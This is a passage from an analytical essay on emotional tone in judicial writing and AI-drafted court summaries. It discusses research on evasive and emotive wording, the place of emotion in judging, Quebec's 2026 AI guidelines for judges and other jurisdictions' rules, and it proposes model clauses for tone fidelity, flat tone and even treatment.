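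That percentage partly reflects how the researchers defined the problem. Almost any psychological cause makes an act seem less freely chosen, and Canadian judges must consider an offender's degree of responsibility when sentencing, so "He was drunk at the time" may be true and relevant. Still, some explanations were misleading in a way that a check for emotional words would get backwards. "He lost his temper" contains more feeling than "he chose to attack her", but it makes the violence sound involuntary.

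Coates and Wade also cite earlier findings that judges tended to give longer sentences when they said the cause of the assault lay in the offender, and shorter ones when they described the cause as something other than violence. The wording may not have influenced the sentence, since a judge who thinks a crime is less serious will probably choose both milder words and a milder punishment.

Courts have tried to correct such language, and sometimes to require it. In *How Language Shapes Response to Sexual Violence*, a set of training slides for judges, Bayliff (2014) warns about the "invisible perpetrator". In a 2006 Nebraska case, the defence persuaded the judge to ban the words "rape" and "sexual assault" from the trial, arguing that they state a legal conclusion. That is a fair concern before a verdict, but a witness who cannot say "rape" may have to say "intercourse", which also implies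 a conclusion, that she consented.

### One push, three sentences

Suppose a security guard called Marsh pushes a customer called Owen down some steps, and the fall breaks her wrist. A drafter could write:

| Version | Sentence | Emotional wording? | Says who did what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotive | Marsh viciously hurled poor Owen down the steps and shattered her wrist. | Yes | Yes |
| Evasive | Owen sustained a wrist injury during an incident on the steps. | No | No |
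| Plain and complete | Marsh pushed Owen down the steps, and the fall broke her wrist. | No | Yes |

The last version shows that a drafter can name the actor without emotional language. A sentence can also be emotional without naming the actor. "A heartbreaking tragedy unfolded on the steps" doesn't mention Marsh. Lawyers also use phrases of this kind. Horl and Macleod (2025), in *The ultimate violation*, classify the euphemisms for rape in closing arguments from four American trials, and the phrase in their title is emotional without naming the act.

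If Marsh denies the push, the plain version has to become "Owen says that Marsh pushed her down the steps". If nobody knows how she fell, the evasive version is close to the best available. A rule against hiding the actor therefore needs an exception for facts that the source leaves open or the parties dispute.

Software can check for much of this without measuring emotion. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists passive sentences and actions turned into nouns among the forms of bias in political text, and notes that both favour the person whose role they hide. It also lists the use of "but" to undercut what comes before it. "Owen broke her wrist, but Marsh was doing his job" favours Marsh without using any emotional words.

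### Emotion as a source of knowledge

The language studies show that removing emotion does not guarantee accuracy. Some legal scholars go further and argue that judges need emotion to decide well. Henderson (1988) defends this view in *The Dialogue of Heart and Head*, a response to a lecture by US Supreme Court justice William Brennan. On Henderson's account, feelings carry information about what is at stake for people, and they interact with reasoning whether or not a judge admits it. Feelings are more dangerous when a judge denies having them, because the judge then cannot question them.

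Brennan's example was *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), about people whose welfare payments the state had stopped. Empathy with them drew the Court's attention to a relevant fact, that people who depend on welfare cannot easily wait. This helped the Court see that a hearing after the payments had ended came too late.

Henderson's main example of emotion misleading a judge is the *Baby M* case in New Jersey. Mary Beth Whitehead had agreed to bear a child for a couple, the Sterns, for $10,000, but found she could not give the baby up. The trial judge enforced the contract and ended her parental rights. Henderson finds the opinion "striking in its fury and bias against her", and thinks anger led the judge to pass over adoption law, which gave birth mothers time to change their minds. Henderson faults the judge for failing to recognise the anger and ask whether it justified the ruling, not for feeling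 it.

The state's supreme court declared the contract illegal in 1988 and acknowledged the pain on both sides. Yet this more compassionate court, like the trial court, gave custody to the Sterns. Henderson also has to infer the trial judge's anger from the prose. If the judge had used AI to make the opinion calm and courteous, as Re imagines an angry judge might, readers would have had less reason to suspect that anger had affected the legal analysis.

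*Emotional Regulation and Judicial Behavior* (Maroney, 2011) discusses what judges should do with their feelings. In a companion article the same year, Maroney traced the ideal of the emotionless judge from Hobbes onwards and called it a "cultural script". Today's milder version allows judges to have feelings as long as they put them aside. Sonia Sotomayor said much the same at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 2009.

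Maroney objects that nobody tells judges how to do this, and that the obvious method, suppression, works badly. It takes mental effort, impairs memory and can increase a feeling's influence while making that influence harder to see. This may have happened to mock jurors who became harsher after being told to ignore emotional evidence. Maroney instead recommends "engagement", in which judges prepare for emotional cases, think about a feeling when it arises, and learn from it afterwards. Medical educators have begun to train doctors in a similar way.

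Maroney was the first to combine research on emotion regulation with research on judges, so most of the evidence comes from people who aren't judges. It does not show that judges who engage with their feelings rule more fairly. The case against avoidance is stronger, because a judge's duties include looking at upsetting evidence. Whoever removed all the feeling from a summary would be choosing a form of avoidance for the judge.

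Some emotions may have a place in law while others do not. In *Empathy, Narrative, and Victim Impact Statements* (1996), the law professor Susan Bandes argued that victims' stories can make it harder to hear the defendant's. Bandes thought that victim impact statements in death penalty cases encourage vengeance and make jurors less able to see the defendant as a person. Bandes asked which emotions suit a particular legal decision, which is a more useful question than whether emotion belongs in law at all. A drafting tool cannot answer that question by counting words.

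### Who gets the sympathy

Sceptics reply that people do not feel for everyone equally. Henderson quotes Mark Yudof, then a law school dean, who warned that relying on the "human voice" risks "bias, prejudice, and passion". Martha Minow, a legal scholar more sympathetic to Henderson's aims, also distinguished the emotion of sympathy from the equal respect that the law commands. Henderson answers that equal respect must rest on empathy.

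That answer explains why someone might come to value equal respect, but not how a judge can give it to a person who arouses no empathy. The marijuana experiment, in which judges were much more lenient with the dying accountant than with the unemployed 19-year-old, suggests this is a real difficulty. If the judges had trusted their sympathies more, the gap might have been wider.

Uneven sympathy can also look like neutrality. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a man challenged an affirmative action plan after his employer promoted a woman instead. Minow noticed that Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent gave a generous account of the man but did not describe the woman's career or ambitions. Henderson sees this as a reason for judges to widen their empathy, but a sceptic could equally conclude that judges should distrust empathy and require the same facts about both people.

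The sceptics' position is stronger for drafters than for judges. A judge has the authority to decide that someone's suffering matters and can give reasons that a higher court may review. The software, clerk or officer writing a summary has no such authority. But restraint should not require a drafter to delete feelings. *Quantifying Media Representation Dynamics Across 25 Years of News Reporting* (2026) reports that, in news coverage of police-involved deaths, officials' views received much more space than civilians', and that officials spoke largely about procedure while other passages expressed outrage and anger at the police. Cutting emotional language from such coverage would probably remove more of what bereaved families said than of what officials said.

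### What AI does to empathy in a decision

Contini, Minissale and Bergman Blix (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and real decisions*, argue that AI leaves out the mixture of thought and feeling at the centre of legal decisions. They draw on observations of deliberations and interviews with Italian judges and prosecutors. One of their examples is a system that predicts rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy by learning from published judgments. Its data omit the hearings and the judges' discussions, and replace the flow of the argument with labels for facts and law.

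The war-crimes experiment strengthens this point, because the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character. A model trained on those reasons would miss part of what influenced the rulings.

Whether that is a loss depends on the influence. Few people would want a model to learn a judge's unstated dislike of Serbs or of remorseless men, but if judges leave out of their reasons how frightened a witness seemed, the model may lack information that bears on the facts. Contini and colleagues' objection is strongest against systems that predict or suggest a ruling. They accept that AI may have legitimate uses in courts, and a judge who reads an AI summary can still meet the parties and respond to them emotionally. Their comparison of real deliberations with the way AI works does not show whether judges who use chatbots feel less empathy.

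### Which standards survive

The three arguments put different pressure on the three standards of neutrality:

| Argument | Tone fidelity | Flat tone | Even treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm wording can hide who acted | Fails if the source is evasive | Fails | Survives if the test covers grammar |
| Judges need emotion to understand a case | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| People give sympathy unevenly | Weakened | Gains a little support | Survives |

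A faithful summary of a police statement that "an officer-involved shooting occurred" would repeat its failure to say who fired. Tone fidelity would not prevent this, because the summary keeps the emotional content of the source. An auditor could detect the problem with a matched-pair test of even treatment, giving the tool the same shooting twice, once with an officer as the shooter and once with a civilian, and comparing how often the summaries name the shooter. A tool that never named the shooter would still pass, so courts would also need a rule that drafts say who did what wherever the source does.

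The argument about uneven sympathy only weakly supports a flat tone, because a flatly worded summary could still include the facts that moved the judges.

Asylum claims show especially clearly how flat wording can mislead. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee must have a "well-founded fear" of persecution, so fear is part of the legal test. Suppose an applicant says, "Soldiers took my brother, and I was too frightened to sleep at home after that." A flat version might read, "Following the detention of a relative, the applicant changed address." This omits both the fear and the soldiers, whose involvement may be the best evidence that the fear was well founded.

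Tone fidelity would keep both, but it puts applicants who describe terrible events calmly at a disadvantage. Their summaries will also be calm, which a decision-maker may wrongly take as a sign of lying. A better summary would report the events in full and quote the applicant, so that a calm manner does not result in missing detail. The drafter should not add terror that the applicant never expressed. Even-handed treatment also needs some adjustment, since the government's lawyer has no fear to compare with the applicant's. The useful comparison is with other applicants, for instance by changing only the nationality in the file and comparing the summaries.

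The victim's distress and the offender's remorse can both count at sentencing. A flat summary could leave out both while still describing the crime, which would be unfair to the offender as well as the victim. Even treatment should mean applying the same rules to both people, such as quoting each person's own words and not writing that the victim "was devastated" while the offender "claimed to be sorry". It should not mean describing equal amounts of feeling, because one person may have suffered far more.

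The Supreme Court faced a similar problem of wording in *California v. Brown* (1987). The trial judge had told jurors in a death penalty case not to be swayed by "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice, public opinion or public feeling". The majority upheld the instruction, reading it as a ban on only "mere" sympathy, which would leave jurors free to respond to the evidence about the defendant's life. Brennan dissented, arguing that an ordinary juror would take it to exclude all sympathy, although the defendant's best hope was that jurors would feel some after hearing about his psychological problems and harsh childhood. An instruction to a drafting tool to "avoid emotional language" has the same ambiguity. The court may want to exclude only the drafter's own feelings, but the tool could also remove mentions of the victim's grief and the offender's remorse.

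## Quebec's 2026 guidelines for judges and what other AI rules say about tone

Court rules on AI mostly don't address emotional language, which avoids ambiguity but gives judges little help with tone. The guidelines that Quebec's courts adopted in 2026 come closest to addressing it, because they try to distinguish rephrasing a text from characterising its facts.

### Invented case law and a new set of guidelines

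In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited case law that did not exist. The judgment was for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case in the province's Superior Court, according to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites invented Supreme Court of Canada decisions. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, although Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, treats it as fact.

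The case probably sped up the guidelines more than it caused them. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that the case "helped create a sense of urgency" as the judiciary worked on rules. According to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), several of the court's judges were already using AI tools on their own without oversight by 2024, and the court set up a supervised trial in response.

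The chief justices of the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court and the Court of Québec, together with the chief municipal judge, signed the guidelines on 31 August 2026. The press release, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describes them as recommendations meant to help judges use AI properly and show the public what judges may do with it.

### What Quebec's judges may ask AI to do

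The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* allow judges to use AI to correct, revise, rephrase or translate text they have already written. The help must be "purely linguistic" and does not extend to draft judgments, which a separate section on confidentiality also advises judges to keep out of AI tools. A judge could therefore have AI polish a speech or perhaps a plain-language version of a published ruling.

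The guidelines also advise against using AI to analyse or characterise facts, assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome, or draft the reasons for it.

A second set of guidelines applies to some of the same judges. On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, replaced its 2024 guidelines. The new edition covers Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal but not the province's other courts. According to Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, it sorts uses of AI into permitted, limited and prohibited. Limited uses carry a high risk and require independent checking.

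| Task | Quebec's courts | Canadian Judicial Council |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the judge's own text | Yes, except draft judgments | Permitted |
| Translate draft reasons | Not recommended | Limited |
| Summarise documents | Only if strictly descriptive | Permitted, with checking |
| Prepare a chronology | From facts the judge has identified | From undisputed facts |
| Look for inconsistencies in evidence | Not recommended | Limited |
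| Assess credibility | Not recommended | Prohibited |

The row on inconsistencies is disputed. *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire* (Vernier, 2026) reports that Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the substance of Quebec's guidelines but objects that limiting AI to summaries that repeat what people said wastes its ability to spot contradictions. He would have preferred compulsory training before judges use the tools. He has a point about contradictions, but finding one is often the first step in deciding whom to believe, a decision Quebec reserves for the judge. His complaint that the guidelines contain only prohibitions is less fair, since they also list permitted tasks and include an eight-step checklist.

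### Where rephrasing becomes characterising

The line between rephrasing and characterising is clear in easy cases. Suppose a judge has written a few sentences about the fight between Cole and Reed, and asks AI to improve the style:

| Judge's sentence | AI's version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cole hit Reed. | Cole struck Reed. | Almost nothing |
| Cole hit Reed twice. | Cole pummelled Reed. | The blows sound worse and their number is gone |
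| Reed said he was afraid. | Reed claimed he was afraid. | Reed sounds less believable |
| Cole hit Reed. | Cole attacked Reed. | Cole seems to have started the fight |
| Cole took Reed's phone. | Cole stole Reed's phone. | Cole has committed a crime |

Only the first change is purely linguistic. The last characterises the facts in the strict sense, because *qualification des faits* in legal French usually means putting facts into a legal category, such as theft. "Claimed" hints at a view of Reed's credibility, and "attacked" may settle a dispute over who was the aggressor. The guidelines rule out both.

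"Pummelled" is harder to classify. It would make most readers think worse of Cole, but it doesn't put the punches in a legal category or, if both men agree that there were two, favour either side of a disputed fact. A judge could reasonably see it as a matter of style, and nothing in the guidelines contradicts that view. They list bias and cognitive anchoring (fixing on the first answer one sees) among the risks that judges should recognise, but do not mention tone or emotion.

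The guidelines also draw the line between style and interpretation in two different ways. Under section 4.3, judges should not use AI if doing so has the "effect or purpose" of assessing credibility or interpreting disputed facts. On that test, changing "said" to "claimed" is a problem even if the judge asked only for better style. But the question in the optional checklist is whether the judge's *instructions* aim at interpretation. A judge who types "improve the style" can truthfully answer no, and the model may still make that change, as models have changed meaning in student essays when asked only to fix the grammar. The judge would have to catch the change in a later step, which requires checking the full output.

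Rephrasing is at least easy to check. The judge wrote the original, knows what it meant and can compare the two versions line by line, which is much less work than checking a summary against 300 pages of testimony. Tracked changes would help. The judge may still notice "pummelled" and keep it because it reads better.

Translation needs the same care. The French phrase *il prétend que* can become "he maintains that" or "he claims that", and the second sounds more doubtful. The translator has to decide how much doubt the judge intended. That is a good reason for the Canadian Judicial Council to treat translating draft reasons as riskier than polishing them.

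### Summaries that select nothing

The guidelines make a second distinction for summaries. AI may help with "descriptive selection", which means reporting what someone said or wrote, and in what order, in a way that a reader can check against the source. It may not help with "normative selection", which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible.

This works for a chronology, because the judge has already picked the events. It is close to impossible for a summary, because cutting a 3,000-word document to 400 words requires deciding what matters. When OpenAI's o1 and Llama summarised the Swiss immigration decision for a judge, both left out the court's criticism of officials. Every sentence in such a summary can be descriptive and checkable even though the model has made a normative choice about what to include.

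Rodriguez's test with Merlin suggests a partial solution. A broad request produced 12 pages, of which only two or three were relevant. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez describes having to build some judgments about the facts and claims into the next prompt. This lets the judge make some of the value-based choices about what to include, as Quebec's courts want. But the judge has to know the case well enough to write that prompt, and judges who don't yet know the case are the most tempted to rely on a summary.

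Summaries matter more because they may end up in rulings. Under the Quebec guidelines, a judge can use descriptive AI text as a starting point, or even for the "descriptive or contextual" part of a text, after checking it fully, changing it where needed and taking responsibility for it. The checklist advises against drafting reasons from AI text but makes the same exception. So a judge apparently cannot ask AI to polish a draft account of the facts, but could base that account on an AI summary. For tone, this seems backwards, because the judge's own draft at least started with the judge's view of the evidence.

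The exception is probably small for now. Judges should not give AI identifiable information, notes on a current case or anything the law protects, and the checklist warns that very little information about a judge's deliberations falls outside those categories. The exception will matter more once the courts deploy approved, secure tools, which none of the four has done yet.

### Rules outside Quebec

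England and Wales has shorter guidance, the UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*, last revised in October 2025. It lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task but advises against relying on AI for legal analysis. It warns that AI output will reflect biases in the training data and refers judges to their handbook on equal treatment. It also requires judges to read the underlying documents themselves. This protects against a slanted summary better than any rule about wording, although a judge who reads the summary first may still form an impression from it.

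In the United States, the Administrative Office of the federal courts issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025. Its director, Robert Conrad, described the guidance in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, after two federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. The guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI, recommends checking all output independently, and suggests considering whether to disclose AI use.

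UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, are 15 broad, non-binding principles. Resolution 615/2025 from Brazil's National Council of Justice is more specific. It allows AI to help draft rulings on the judge's instructions and under the judge's review. Using AI to improve work a person has already done counts as low risk if it does not materially change the result. This is a better test for rephrasing than whether the change is "purely linguistic". Judges may choose whether to mention AI in a ruling, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use.

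The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers AI in general. Annex III treats a system as high-risk if it helps judges to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. That probably includes a tool that summarises evidence for a judge. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and build in automatic logs, which users must keep for at least six months. Under the 2024 text, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so the start date depends on that amendment.

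The Act mentions tone as an example of lower risk. Under its preamble, a tool may fall outside the high-risk category if it only improves work that a person has finished, for instance by giving a document a more professional tone. That makes sense for most business letters, but it overlooks how words like "claimed" and "pummelled" can slant a judge's account of a fight.

| Rules | Emotional tone | Bias | AI drafting | Disclosure | Records |
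|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | No | Named as a risk | Descriptive parts only | Not required | Suggested in the checklist |
| England and Wales | No | Judges should correct for it | Summaries and memos | Not generally required | No |
| US interim guidance | Not in Conrad's account | Not in Conrad's account | No delegation of decisions | Judges should consider it | Not in Conrad's account |
| UNESCO | No | Non-discrimination principle | Under human oversight | Transparency principle | Auditability principle |
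| Brazil | No | Courts must monitor it | Under the judge's review | Optional | Automatic internal log |
| EU AI Act | Only as a low-risk example | Developers must check data | High-risk if it interprets facts or law | Users must inform people affected | Automatic logs |

None of the six appears to require emotional neutrality by name. The rules on bias could cover a tool that describes women's fear as weaker than men's, but they would not cover one that exaggerates everyone's feelings equally.

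Not disclosing AI use is harder to defend for tone than for other errors. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports the Council's reasoning that a judge need not disclose AI use any more than the use of a law clerk or a spelling checker. But unlike a spelling checker, AI can change "said" to "claimed". Lee objects that a losing party can detect AI only through a citation that doesn't check out, and a slanted verb leaves no such evidence. The Council does expect courts, as institutions, to explain how they evaluated their AI systems. A court could meet part of that duty by testing for tone and publishing the results.

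### Two rules that sound relevant

Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover software that analyses a written text to set the tone of an article, because no biometric data are involved. A court could therefore use an emotion lexicon to check its AI summaries without breaching the ban. The same reasoning would not cover software that watched a witness's face for signs of fear, because that software would use biometric data. Brazil's resolution bans biometric emotion recognition in its courts.

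In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's reliability tests if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual rulemaking timetable, the earliest it could take effect is December 2027.

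Rule 707 would do little about tone. Like Rule 403, it would not apply to staff memos or sentencing, so it would not have stopped the Pelkey video. It could matter to a party trying to prove that a document was slanted. If the party offered a sentiment classifier's score without an expert, the judge would first have to decide whether the classifier was reliable, and that would be difficult to show for most classifiers.

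### Model clauses for the three standards

Appeals are a weak way to enforce a rule on tone. In *Cojocaru*, a trial judge had copied large parts of the plaintiffs' submissions almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. A challenger must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not decided the issues independently. Lee thinks a ruling written with AI would probably not survive this test. That may be right if the AI supplied the reasoning, but a ruling in which it only made a few verbs stronger would easily survive.

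Courts do step in when the problem is more serious. In April 2026 the Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d’hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). Ziegler and Cyr (2026) report in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* that invented cases were central to the arbitrator's reasoning and that he had in effect delegated the drafting of his reasons to a third party. A loaded adjective will rarely justify annulment. Courts have more power over tone before a ruling, when they can test a tool, correct a draft or refuse to buy the tool.

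The three standards conflict when they govern the same words. The clauses below avoid most of this conflict by applying each standard to something different: the first to what the sources express, the second to the drafter's own wording, and the third to how a tool behaves across many cases.

**Tone fidelity**

> A draft must report any feeling in a source that could bear on an issue before the court. It must attribute the feeling to the person who expressed it, using that person's words where practical. It must not add feelings or make those in the source stronger or weaker.

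To enforce this, a court would need the source and the tool's first draft, which California already requires police to keep for AI-assisted reports. Links from each sentence to the record, like those Merlin provides, would make checking faster. But they would not reveal feelings the draft left out, so a reviewer should also read some sources in full. If the draft only summarises the record, the court could ask both parties for corrections before the judge relies on it. This would take time, and judges would rightly refuse to share a memo that revealed their thinking.

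**Flat tone**

> Outside quotations and reports of what people felt, a draft must use plain words, and none that only express approval, disapproval or intensity. It must state who did what wherever the source does.

Software could flag words such as "savagely" for a person to review. The court should not set a maximum score, because that would reward vague wording. The last sentence of the clause guards against vagueness, and a reviewer can apply it by checking that the draft says who did each act. The draft would still need to attribute disputed facts.

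**Even treatment**

> When the facts are comparable, a tool must describe people in comparable terms, whatever their gender, race, nationality or side in the case. It does not have to describe equal amounts of feeling.

No one can prove a breach of this clause from a single draft, so it belongs in the contract with the vendor. The court would run matched-pair tests on many files before buying the tool and again after every update, and could suspend the tool if it failed. This would not work for a judge who uses a public chatbot, because the court cannot control when the model changes. The court could at most ask the judge to keep the original text and the AI version.

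A summary of the fight outside the bar could then read: "Cole punched Reed twice in the face. Reed said, 'I was absolutely terrified of him.' Cole said, 'I was afraid of him, so I hit him.'" The drafter's own words are plain, and the summary includes both men's statements that they were afraid. Reed still sounds more frightened than Cole, and the judge has to decide whether he was more frightened.
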